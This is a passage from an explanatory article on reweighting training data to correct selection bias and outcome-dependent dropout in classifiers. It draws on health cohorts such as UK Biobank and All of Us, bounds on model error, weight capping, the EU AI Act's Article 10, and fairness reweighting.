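Other researchers estimate weights from a ratio of distributions, dividing each kind of person's share of the complete sample by their share of the filtered sample. In the group with base rates of 40% in the complete sample and 25% in the filtered one, the ratio is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for positives and 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for negatives. These weights have the same effect as 2 and 1, because only their relative size matters. The odds formula is the first ratio divided by the second. The earlier estimate of β₀ was faulty because its inverse, 1.6, is a correct weight for positives only if negatives have a weight of 0.8 instead of 1.

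With many features, an analyst cannot count every kind of person, but she can train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives someone a 75% chance of coming from the complete one, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) applies such weights to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The method comes from 2020 work by Choi and colleagues on an older kind of image generator.

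For dropout, this classifier could use features, group and outcome together. Retention could then vary with grades or income within a group. Diana and Tolbert's model doesn't allow this variation. But the classifier would need a larger complete sample, with features as well as outcomes. Cortes and colleagues point out that the analyst needs weights only for the people in her training set, which makes the task somewhat easier. They also note that estimated weights may not be exact.

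The complete sample must include outcomes, because features alone can show which kinds of people are missing but not whether those people were positive. In the earlier example of 300 people with identical features, 67 positives and 100 negatives remain. Comparing only features would give each of these 167 people a weight of about 1.8. That restores the total to 300, but 40% of the weighted data would still be positive instead of the original 67%, and the classifier would still reject everyone.

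Hauptmann and Kramer (2026), in *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling*, tested several methods in this situation on eight data sets, including income, employment, credit and medical records. In each, they split the training data in half, removed 90% of the positive examples from one half, and kept the other half complete except for its outcomes. They used the complete half to correct the filtered one, trained random forests on the result, and measured performance on untouched test data. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times for each data set.

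Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the average features of the two samples match, using a flexible measure of similarity. Propensity weighting uses logistic regression to estimate how likely each person is to belong to the filtered sample. Maximum representative subsampling (MRS) trains a classifier to tell the samples apart, deletes the people it most confidently assigns to the filtered sample, and repeats until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two samples. The table shows the AUC for five of the data sets.

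| Data | No correction | Kernel mean matching | Propensity weighting | MRS | No dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Income | 0.838 | 0.820 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.866 |
| Bank marketing | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.906 |
| German credit | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
| Loans | 0.658 | 0.610 | 0.628 | 0.645 | 0.753 |

Making no correction gave the highest AUC in six of the eight data sets and the best average rank. Hauptmann and Kramer caution that most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. They suggest that the features most useful for predicting the outcome also looked the most biased, so methods meant to remove the bias lost useful information.

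The choice of measure also matters, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, and a filter that removes the same proportion of positives everywhere leaves their true ranking unchanged. Even perfect weights could therefore have done little for the AUC, since they would have corrected the predicted probabilities and the cut-off, which AUC does not measure. The gap between the first and last columns probably reflects the information lost when nine-tenths of the positives disappear, which no weighting can restore. The experiment is a clear warning about correcting label-dependent dropout with features alone, but it is not evidence against Diana and Tolbert's method, which uses outcomes and aims to correct the cut-off.

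Hauptmann and Kramer's variant of MRS gives less influence to the features that differ most between the samples, in order to delete fewer people. They applied it to the Gutenberg Brain Study, which examined voting behaviour in a German university city, and used a nationally representative survey for comparison. Employment status, education and occupation differed most. MRS deleted about 501 participants on average, while the variant at its most extreme setting deleted only 143. But at that setting nearly all the influence went to a single feature, sex, which Hauptmann and Kramer advise against. The measured distance between the samples fell from 0.153 to 0.032, but probably in part because the measure also gives less influence to the features that differ most.

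If the complete sample includes both features and outcomes, an analyst can use it to compare models as well as to estimate dropout rates. She can set part of it aside as a test set and compare three models on it: one trained on the rest of the sample, one trained on the reweighted filtered data, and one trained on the two combined. Because no one is missing from the test set, the comparison can show which model works best even if the assumptions behind the weights are wrong.

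## What can be done without a complete sample?

An analyst with no complete sample may still have complete records for one group. In Blum and Stangl's model, the analyst can use them to work out the other group's retention rate, β, because the two groups have the same base rate. Suppose group A's records are complete and 50% positive, while group B's filtered records are 33% positive. If B's true base rate is also 50%, dropout has halved its odds of a positive outcome from 1 to 1/2, so β is 0.5 and each remaining positive in group B should count twice.

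Borrowing a base rate is the weakest substitute for a complete sample, because the correction depends entirely on the borrowed rate. If the true share of positives in group B is only 40%, the true odds are 2/3, β is 0.75 and the right weight is 1.33. A flexible model trained with a weight of 2 would accept members of B whose true chance of being positive is above 40%. Without weights, it would accept those above 57%. The correct cut-off is 50%, so the correction replaces an error of 7 percentage points with one of 10 in the other direction. With these numbers, borrowing makes the cut-off less accurate whenever B's true base rate is below about 41%, and there is no way to tell from the filtered data whether it is.

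Wrong labels can also make the method fail. In Blum and Stangl's example where missing negatives and mislabelled positives offset each other, the two groups' recorded base rates already match, so the estimated weight is 1. But half of the people in B whom the best classifier would accept now have negative labels, so ERM does not favour that classifier over one that rejects everyone in B.

### Weighting people by their chance of taking part

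A census or population register covers nearly everyone but seldom records the outcome that a model is meant to predict. It can still show which kinds of people are missing from the study. As with a complete sample, the analyst trains a classifier to tell the study's records from the census's, using variables such as age, sex and education. Each study record then gets a weight of (1 − P)/P, where P is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the record came from the study.

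Suppose a study contains 600 university graduates and 200 other people, and the census sample contains 300 graduates and 400 others. P is 2/3 for graduates and 1/3 for the others, so their weights are 1/2 and 2. The weighted study then has the same number of people in each group as the census sample.

Like any correction that uses only features, this one fails if people who match on the variables used are more or less likely to take part depending on their outcome. A census with health questions is therefore more useful for correcting a disease model than one that covers only age and sex.

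### Who is missing from UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a health database of about half a million volunteers. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compares these volunteers with a sample of 687,491 people from the 2011 census, restricted to the same ages and areas. The census had a 95% response rate. The paper's model of participation started with 4,820 predictors, made from about ten census questions and their pairwise combinations, and kept the useful ones.

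| | Census | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| Women | 50.8% | 54.6% | 51.2% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Unemployed | 3.3% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |

The volunteers were older than the people invited, yet fewer than half as many reported poor health. The weights brought every figure in the table close to the census, which is expected because the model used these variables.

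Relationships between variables are a harder test of weighting, and they matter more for prediction. Van Alten and colleagues checked 21 of them, and all differed between the volunteers and the census. For example, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely to in UK Biobank. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in relationships between yes-or-no variables and 78% in the others. When the researchers rebuilt the weights without the two variables in each yes-or-no relationship, the weights still removed about 69%, which is the best guide for a developer whose outcome is not in the census. Weighting also made the estimates less precise, because the weighted data were only as informative as a representative sample about a third the size.

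One of these relationships shows how complicated real dropout can be. People in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work in the census, but only 30 points less likely in UK Biobank. Combined with the published averages, this implies that about 15% of people in poor health had paid work in the population, compared with 29% among the volunteers. A model trained on the volunteers would therefore greatly overestimate employment among people in poor health. The figures also imply that, within this group, people with jobs were more than twice as likely to volunteer as those without. Among everyone else, people with jobs were about a quarter less likely to volunteer, probably because so many retired people did, so no single retention rate for employed people could correct the sample for both groups.

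Weighting can also change findings about outcomes the census does not record. In the unweighted data, people who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than 7.5 hours a week. With weights, the ratio was 2.03. Estimates for other lifestyle risks changed little.

*Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023) reports that weights based on 14 variables mostly changed the size of genetic effects and seldom their direction. *Participation bias in the estimation of heritability and genetic correlation* (2025) argues that such weights do not account for genes, which may influence who volunteers in ways the other variables do not capture.

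### A sicker sample in the United States

The All of Us Research Program, a US health database that aims to enrol a million people, deliberately recruits from groups that medical research has neglected. Kambara, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, compared 310,533 of its participants with the national health survey NHANES. Women made up 63% of All of Us and 51% of the survey, while college graduates made up 46% and 33%. Black people were over-represented, at 19% against 11%, and people without health insurance were under-represented, at 7% against 13%. All of Us participants also reported worse health, with 23% describing it as fair or poor, compared with 17% in the survey. This is the reverse of the pattern in UK Biobank, possibly because many All of Us participants joined through healthcare providers.

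Kambara and colleagues then weighted the participants and compared relationships between pairs of variables with those in NHANES. The estimates agreed more closely after weighting, with R² (a measure of fit that equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a line) rising from 0.74 to 0.96. However, they tested only the ten variables they had used to build the weights. The benchmark is also imperfect, because NHANES interviewed 51% of the people it selected before the pandemic and 35% afterwards, and uses its own weights to make up for the rest.

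In *Weighting the United States All of Us Research Program data*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2024) tested their weights more strictly, on health measures they had not used to build them. They built the weights by raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one variable, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. They raked on age, sex, race, region, income and home ownership, and used the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) as the benchmark.

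| | NHIS | All of Us | All of Us, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 31.2% | 32.2% | 29.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Diabetes | 9.3% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Drinks alcohol | 86.6% | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| Has ever smoked | 16.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Has health insurance | 88.9% | 94.8% | 93.3% |

The average gap fell only from 6.25 to 5.07 percentage points, and the estimates for hypertension and coronary artery disease got worse. Even this improvement is doubtful, because most of it comes from smoking. The NHANES figures that Kambara and colleagues report imply that about 40% of American adults have smoked, so the 16.1% figure probably reflects a different question. Without smoking, the average gap falls from 3.7 to 3.3 points.

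Education may explain part of the failure. College graduates made up 67% of the people Wang and colleagues analysed but 30% of the NHIS, and the final weights did not include education. After weighting, graduates still made up 66%.

The high share of graduates also suggests a second round of dropout among people who had already joined the programme. Wang and colleagues could use only the 100,391 participants who had answered every relevant question, and 78% of those were non-Hispanic white, compared with 56% of the participants Kambara and colleagues studied. *Utilizing the All of Us Dataset* (2026) found a similar loss among Hispanic people, who were over 19% of all participants but 6.9% of those in its survey data. An analyst who uses only part of a database therefore needs weights for that part, because weights for the whole database do not account for people who joined and then skipped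 a questionnaire.

Weights can also fail to correct a relationship that is well known from other data. Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *To weight or not to weight?*, tested weighting on the link between sex and colorectal cancer. National figures put women's odds of the disease at roughly 66% to 76% of men's. In All of Us, the unweighted estimate was 91%, and weighting moved it further from that range, to 95%. In a Michigan hospital database, weighting lowered the estimate from 85% to 80% or 71%, depending on the type of weight. In UK Biobank, the estimate was already within the range at 68%, and weighting barely changed it. Chen, Guide and colleagues (2025), in *RAILS*, developed a newer weighting method for All of Us that automatically selects which combinations of variables to match, and they report less bias than existing methods in simulations.

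Some people are missing from the benchmarks as well. All of Us does not enrol people in prison, and the NHIS leaves out both prisoners and residents of long-term care homes. Researchers therefore cannot use weights derived from the NHIS to estimate how many people from these groups a database lacks.

Analysts can do more when they have records for the people who did not join. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* (2026) studied a genetic database at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose health system holds medical records for both members and non-members. Using those records, the researchers predicted who had joined with an AUC of 0.85. Patients with a primary care doctor there had more than eight times the odds of joining. With weights based on the predictions, the researchers reproduced 54% more of the genetic associations known from earlier work.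 However, the target population is the health system's own patients, so the weights do not account for people who never became patients.

### Prediction models built on volunteers

Most of this research concerns averages and associations. There is less evidence on prediction models, and their developers often adjust the predictions to match the target population instead. *Prediction of incident heart failure in individuals without prior cardiovascular disease* (2026) describes SCORE2-HF, a European model of heart failure risk. Its developers used data from UK Biobank and 24 other studies to estimate how much each risk factor raises a person's risk. They then adjusted the overall level of risk to match the incidence of heart failure by age and sex in each region, and tested the model on separate data from England, Norway and Estonia.

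This resembles correcting a classifier's scores with a known base rate, and it has the same weakness. It corrects the average risk but takes the relative risks from the volunteers. If volunteering distorts the relative risks too, as it seems to have done for the link between physical activity and death in UK Biobank, the model will still rank some people wrongly.

Volunteers can also be misleading as test data. *External validation of the accuracy of cardiovascular risk prediction tools* (2025) tested four established calculators of cardiovascular risk on UK Biobank volunteers with psoriasis or inflammatory arthritis. One of them, QRISK3, often predicted more disease than occurred. The volunteers may have been healthier than ordinary patients with the same recorded risk factors, so this result alone is not a good reason to lower QRISK3's predictions.

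Kim, Rogers and Wang (2026) come closest to directly testing weights in machine learning. In *Machine learning models for chronic disease risks using complex survey data*, they trained models to predict hypertension and diabetes from NHANES with and without the survey's own weights, and found that the weights moderately affected accuracy. They suggest that weights may matter little once a model includes the variables that determine who is in the sample. This fits the theory for dropout that depends only on recorded features. But the survey's weights mainly correct for deliberate oversampling and non-response in a random sample, and the distortion from volunteering could be larger.

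### An upper bound on a model's error

All of these weights require population data on every variable that affects who takes part. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, by Kara Liu, Maggie Wang and Russ Altman, drops that requirement. Their method leaves the model unchanged and estimates how badly it could perform in the target population.

Suppose a hospital has trained a model to predict heart disease, and both income and disability affect who becomes its patient. The hospital has national data on individuals' incomes, but for disability it has only the national average. It computes

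upper bound = average over its patients of (w × φ × loss),

where the loss measures how wrong the model is about a patient.

The factor w corrects for variables that have full national data. If low-income people are 25% of the patients and 50% of the population, w is 2 for each low-income patient and 2/3 for every other patient.

The factor φ allows for the remaining selection variables by assuming the worst case. Suppose the patients at one income level all have the same features, and a tenth of them are disabled. Heart disease affects 40% of the disabled patients and 10% of the others, or 13% overall. If the model predicts no heart disease for any of them, its error in the hospital is 13%. In the population, its error could be from 10% to 40%, depending on how many people are disabled. For each patient with heart disease, φ is the highest rate divided by the overall rate, 0.40/0.13 ≈ 3.1.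 Multiplying the 13% error by 3.1 gives the upper bound of 40%.

In symbols, for a patient with features x, outcome y and income ũ,

φ = max P(x, y | ũ, u*, S=1) / P(x, y | ũ, S=1),

where the maximum is over the possible values u* of the remaining selection variables. The proof rests on the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest component. The population's rate of heart disease at a given income is an average of the rates for disabled and other people, in unknown proportions, so it cannot be higher than the larger of the two.

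That step requires the hospital's rates for disabled and other people to hold nationally. Liu, Wang and Altman therefore assume that, among people with the same values for all the selection variables, being in the data is unrelated to the features and the outcome. They also assume that every kind of person in the population has some chance of appearing in the data, and that the loss is never negative.

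The bound can be loose even when these assumptions hold. If 30% of people at this income level are disabled, the model's true error is 19%, less than half the bound. The hospital knows the national disability rate, but the formula does not use it. The formula also takes the worst case separately for each outcome. For patients with heart disease, the worst case is a population in which everyone is disabled, and for healthy patients it is one in which nobody is. The bound for a model that was wrong about everyone would be 40% + 90% = 130%.

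### Finding the remaining selection variables

The hospital may not know that disability affects who becomes a patient. To find variables like this, Liu, Wang and Altman test those in the data that are neither the outcome nor inputs to the model. They assume the chance of selection depends on a weighted sum of these candidate variables, and choose the coefficients so that the reweighted data match the population's known averages, variances or both. They repeat this on 1,000 random resamples of the data, and treat a variable as a selection variable if its coefficient is clearly different from zero across the resamples.

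The search had an F2 score of 0.84 on synthetic data and 0.81 on All of Us. F2 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to finding the true variables than to avoiding false alarms. But the search can find only variables that the hospital recorded. If people without transport never reach the hospital and nobody recorded who had a car, the bound may be too low.

The method also doesn't cover dropout that depends directly on the outcome. In the 300-person example, where only positives go missing, no recorded variable explains who stayed. Both factors equal 1, so the bound for rejecting everyone is the error in the filtered data, 40%, while the true error is 67%.

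### How tight is the bound in practice?

Liu, Wang and Altman tested the method by creating the selection themselves, so that they knew the true loss. In the All of Us experiments, they treated 255,612 participants as the whole population and filtered them by variables such as income and insurance. They trained models for 30 prediction tasks, pretended to have full population data on different subsets of the five selection variables, and repeated everything with 20 random seeds.

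They measured performance by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and equals 0.69 for a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. The table compares the bound with four ways of estimating the loss by weighting. Calibration chooses weights that make the sample's averages match the population's, and entropy balancing matches the variances as well. An estimate counts as valid if it is no more than a small tolerance below the true loss.

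| Method | Synthetic data: average error | Synthetic data: valid | All of Us: average error | All of Us: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | +0.06 | 90% | +0.06 | 97% |
| Weighting by the fully observed variables | −0.03 | 29% | −0.01 | 82% |
| Raking | −0.01 | 50% | −0.01 | 79% |
| Calibration | −0.01 | 50% | −0.01 | 79% |
| Entropy balancing | −0.01 | 50% | −0.01 | 74% |

The bound was valid far more often, but this comparison favours it because the other methods estimate the true loss itself, and even an unbiased estimate will be too low about half the time. On average, their estimates were closer to the true loss than the bound was. The weights are therefore the better choice for a best guess, and the bound is better when the main concern is to avoid underestimating the loss.

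Whether a margin of 0.06 is acceptable depends on how much the loss rises outside the training data. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers chose tasks in which the loss rose by more than 0.03, so the bound could make a small rise look several times larger than it was. In 5% of the All of Us cases, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.17 or more. The bound remained reasonable even when full population data was available for only one of the five selection variables.

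Strong selection and small samples can make the bound too low, because some kinds of people are then missing from the data entirely. To detect this and other failures, the researchers offer three checks, including a measure of how unequal the weights are. The checks gave much worse readings in synthetic tests with 1,000 people than with 100,000, although the bound was still usually valid.

Liu, Wang and Altman also tested a case of real selection. They trained models to predict hypertension and type 2 diabetes on MIMIC-IV, which holds the records of more than 200,000 emergency patients at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The target population was All of Us. The bound closely matched the true increase in loss on both tasks, and the other methods did much worse. They could not check the predicted increase for a third model, which predicted death in hospital, because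 All of Us has no matching outcome.

The researchers describe All of Us as nationally representative, but the comparisons with NHANES and the NHIS contradict this. The experiment is good evidence that the method can predict how a model will perform when it is moved from one hospital to a large and different group of volunteers, but weaker evidence about the American population. Like Diana and Tolbert's guarantee, the bound covers only the average across the target population. The researchers suggest separate bounds for subgroups as future work.

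### Assuming a limit on unseen selection

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a limit on how strong the unknown part of selection could be, rather than searching for its causes, and then works out the range of results that the limit allows. Liu, Wang and Altman cite a version by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2019), who put a limit on the unknown selection probabilities and derived confidence intervals from it.

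In the 300-person example, 67 positives and 100 negatives remain. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the retention rates but assumes that the rates for positives and negatives differ by at most a factor of Γ.

| Γ | Possible error from rejecting everyone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 31% to 50% |
| 2 | 25% to 57% |
| 3 | 18% to 67% |

Rejecting everyone is the better rule as long as Γ is below 1.5. The analyst can ask whether positives might be missing at a rate above this limit. Among people in poor health, those with jobs were more than twice as likely to join UK Biobank as those without, so a factor of 1.5 is plausible.

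An analyst who knows how many people are missing can bound the error without Γ. A register might show that the group has 300 members, so 133 are absent. Rejecting everyone is then wrong about 67 of the 300 (22%) if none of the absent people are positive, and about 200 (67%) if all of them are. The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case ranges of this kind. They are useful when few people are missing and nearly useless when most are. Only 5.5% of the people invited to UK Biobank joined, so a model with a 10% error among the volunteers could have an error anywhere from about 1% to 95% among everyone invited.

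Liu, Wang and Altman object that analysts choose limits such as Γ arbitrarily and that the resulting ranges can be too wide to use. Their method avoids choosing a limit by assuming that the data contain every cause of selection. Sensitivity analysis allows for unrecorded causes, including the outcome, so it is safer for label-dependent dropout, even when its result is inconclusive.

### Recording who belongs to which group

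An analyst can weight groups differently only if she knows who belongs to each. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, of whom 500 are positive, and half of B's positives are missing from the data. Without a record of group membership, the analyst sees 750 positives and 1,000 negatives. Even if she knows that half the population is positive, she can only give every positive the same weight, 1.33. A model that can infer group membership from other features would then accept members of A above a 43% chance of being positive and members of B only above 60%, when the cut-off should be 50% for both.

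The population data must record the same groups as the sample. *Utilizing the All of Us Dataset* notes that All of Us lets participants describe their gender as non-binary, but no census figures existed for this category, so the researchers could not weight for it.

Privacy law can also be an obstacle. In the European Union, data protection rules restrict the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a limited exception for high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide on university admissions, jobs or credit.

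The article first requires that the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting in which it will be used. A combination of data sets can meet these requirements even if no single one does. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

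The exception allows developers to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. A developer could therefore use ethnicity to estimate retention rates and weight a training set, but could not keep the ethnicity data indefinitely for possible later use.

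Article 10 does not specify how representative the data must be, or whether weighting can make up for missing people. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticizes rules of this kind for leaving developers to guess what counts as an adequate effort.

As adopted, the Act applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to AI systems that are not high-risk. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the dates that now apply.

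## When does reweighting fail or cause harm?

Reweighting uses people in the data to represent similar people who are missing, so it fails if nobody similar is left. If all 200 positives in the 300-person example had dropped out, the data would contain only the 100 negatives, and no choice of weights would turn a negative into a positive. Blum and Stangl avoid this case by assuming β is greater than zero.

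Zero retention is harder to notice when it affects only part of a group. Suppose a group has 100 positives, half with high grades and half with low grades, and a filter removes every positive with low grades. The group's retention rate is 1/2, so the analyst gives each remaining positive a weight of 2. The weighted total is 100 and the base rate is right, but all the remaining positives have high grades. A classifier trained on this data will learn that people with low grades never succeed.

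A low retention rate can also leave no positives in the data by chance. If each of ten positives stays independently with probability 1/10, there is a 35% chance that all ten drop out.

An analyst can fill the gap with records from the complete sample, if it includes enough people of the missing kind. She can also assume that a pattern learned from another group applies to them, but she has no data to test that assumption. If neither option is reasonable, she can exclude these people from the target population, but someone must then make decisions about them without the classifier.

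### A few people standing in for many

Suppose a group has 900 negatives and 100 positives, but only 10 of the positives remain in the data. Giving each of those 10 people a weight of 10 restores the positives' total weight to 100. But if two of them happen to have unusual grades, the model learns as if 20 people did.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average. If people's answers are independent and have the same variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of n people has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

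effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

In this example, the weights sum to 900 + 10 × 10 = 1,000 and their squares sum to 900 + 10 × 100 = 1,900. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/1,900, or about 526, although the data contains 910 people.

Even an effective sample size of 526 overstates the precision of some estimates. Only the ten positives help estimate the true positive rate, and because they all have the same weight, their effective sample size is 10. If the true rate is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 4 points if all 100 positives had stayed.

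A common remedy is to cap the weights. The table shows the results of using the full weight of 10, a cap of 5 or no weighting when each of the 100 positives stays with probability 1/10. The last two columns are for the case where exactly ten positives remain, and the cut-off is for a model flexible enough to fit the group separately.

| Weight for each positive | Average weighted positives (true number 100) | Standard deviation | Effective sample size | Cut-off (correct value 50%) |
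|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 910 | 91% |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 785 | 67% |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 526 | 50% |

The full weight is right on average, but its results vary more. If 7 positives happen to remain, the cut-off is 59%, and if 13 remain, it is 43%. With a cap of 5, the cut-offs are 74% and 61%, which are closer together but both too high. The cap reduces variance but adds bias, because it moves the result back towards the uncorrected one.

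Capping weights helps most when very few people remain. At a retention rate of 1/10, the uncapped weight is 10. If the group began with 100 positives, a weight of 9.2 gives the smallest typical error in the estimated number of positives, so capping barely helps. If it began with 10, the best weight is 5.3, which reduces the typical error from 9.5 people to 6.9.

A cap on weights can also create a new inequality, because the groups with the most dropout get the least complete correction. With a cap of 5, a group that lost half of its positives still gets the full weight of 2, but a group that lost nine-tenths needs a weight of 10 and gets only 5. The model then predicts a positive when the true probability is above 50% in the first group, but only above 67% in the second. An analyst who caps weights should compare the results for each group on complete test data.

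### Dropout that varies within a group

One weight for a whole group can be wrong for most of its members. The earlier example assumes that high and low grades are equally common among would-be graduates. Half of those with high grades and a sixth of those with low grades stay in the data, so the group's weight is 3. If instead everyone with high grades stays but only a fifth of those with low grades do, the weight is 1.67.

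A flexible model trained with weight w accepts people whose true chance is above 1/(1 + wβ), where β is the retention rate for people with the same grades.

| Would-be graduates | Retention rate | Cut-off without weights | Cut-off with one weight for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grades, first version | 1/2 | 67% | 40% |
| Low grades, first version | 1/6 | 86% | 67% |
| High grades, second version | 1 | 50% | 38% |
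| Low grades, second version | 1/5 | 83% | 75% |

In the first version, the weight brings both cut-offs closer to 50%, but the model can still rank people in the wrong order. For example, an applicant with high grades and a true chance of 45% gets a score of 55%, while an applicant with low grades and a true chance of 60% gets 43%. In the second version, the weight does little for people with low grades and makes a correct cut-off wrong for people with high grades.

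Comparing features would reveal both problems, even though the weighted number of would-be graduates, and so the base rate, is correct. In the first version, 75% of the weighted would-be graduates have high grades, compared with about 50% in a complete sample.

One remedy is to estimate a separate retention rate for each range of grades, but this requires a larger complete sample. In the earlier example of a group with a base rate of 40% and a true weight of 2, a complete sample of 100 members gave a 95% range of 1.3 to 3.0. Dividing those members equally among five ranges of grades would leave 20 in each, and the 95% range for each weight would widen to 0.8 to 4.9. A regression that assumes retention changes smoothly with grades would need fewer people, but its weights would be wrong if that assumption were false. Neither approach can account for unrecorded causes of dropout.

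### Missing people and wrong labels together

Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting to match base rates finds the best classifier if positives are missing from group B or have the wrong labels, but not always if there are several kinds of error. Their counterexample is the earlier case of 800 people in which two-thirds of the negatives are missing and half of the positives have negative labels:

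| | In the population | Recorded as positive | Recorded as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the best classifier accepts | 200 positives | 100 | 100 |
| People the best classifier rejects | 600 negatives | 0 | 200 |

The recorded base rate is already correct, so the analyst's weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The best classifier and a rule that rejects everyone each appear to make 100 errors, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) could select either. In the population, the best classifier makes no errors, while the rule that rejects everyone misclassifies 200 people.

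A slightly higher rate of mislabelling breaks the tie in favour of the wrong rule. If 55% of the positives are mislabelled, the data contains 90 positives and 310 negatives. Matching the true base rate now requires a weight of 1.15, which makes the 90 positives count as 103. But the best classifier accepts 110 people with negative labels, so ERM still selects the rule that rejects everyone.

The base rate alone cannot identify the correct adjustment, because the odds of a positive label in the data are

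pβPOS(1 − ν) / ((1 − p)βNEG + pβPOSν).

Even if the analyst knows the true base rate p, she has one equation with three unknowns. She can learn more by rechecking the labels. In the original example, about a third of a random sample of group B's recorded negatives would turn out to be positive. This would imply that the data really contains 200 positives, half of them mislabeled, and 200 negatives. Since only a quarter of the population is positive, she could conclude that negatives are missing and each true negative should count three times.

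This works only if someone can find out the true outcomes. If the same doctors who missed a diagnosis review the records, they may miss it again. Blum and Stangl also prove that a fairness constraint can recover the best classifier in cases like this one if group A is large enough and the outcomes are predictable enough.

### Weights that equalise recorded rates

The term "reweighting" also refers to a popular fairness method that has a different aim. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders designed it to make group membership and outcome statistically independent in the training data. A person in group s with outcome c gets the weight

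w = P(s) × P(c) / P(s and c),

where all three probabilities come from the training data. The numerator is how common such people would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common they are.

Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, illustrate this with ten candidates for promotion in a fire department.

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
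|---|---|---|---|
| White, promoted | 5 | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| White, not promoted | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Hispanic, promoted | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic, not promoted | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Before weighting, 71% of the white candidates and 33% of the Hispanic candidates were promoted. After weighting, both rates are 60%, the rate for all ten candidates.

Dropout weights restore each group's own base rate, while Kamiran–Calders weights give every group the overall rate in the data. The results differ even if the groups' true base rates are equal. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 people are each half positive, and half of B's positives are missing. The base rates in the data are therefore 50% for A, 33% for B and 43% overall. Kamiran–Calders weights raise B's rate to 43% but also lower A's to 43%. A flexible model would then have a cut-off of 57% for both groups. This improves B's cut-off, which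 was 67%, but worsens A's, which was correct before reweighting.

If the true base rates differ, these weights can cause harm even when nobody is missing and every label is correct. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues showed this in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026). They simulated people in two groups whose chance of a medical event depended on their group and three other variables. The event affected 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, which made up either a fifth or half of the population. For each of the six combinations of event rate and group size, they generated 3,000 data sets of 10,000 people, trained models on 70% of each and tested them on the rest.

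The table shows how the weights affected the higher-prevalence group when the model was a logistic regression. The missed-case rate is the share of true cases that the model fails to identify.

| Group with the higher prevalence | Prevalence in each group | Rise in its missed-case rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 13.5% and 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
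| Half the population | 13.5% and 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| Half the population | 10% and 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| Majority (80%) | 10% and 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

The missed-case rate for the minority group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The difference in missed-case rates between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of this apparent gain in fairness came from missing more cases in the minority group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it alone would not have revealed the harm. The same pattern appeared with six types of classifier, including neural networks, with the minority group's missed-case rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points.

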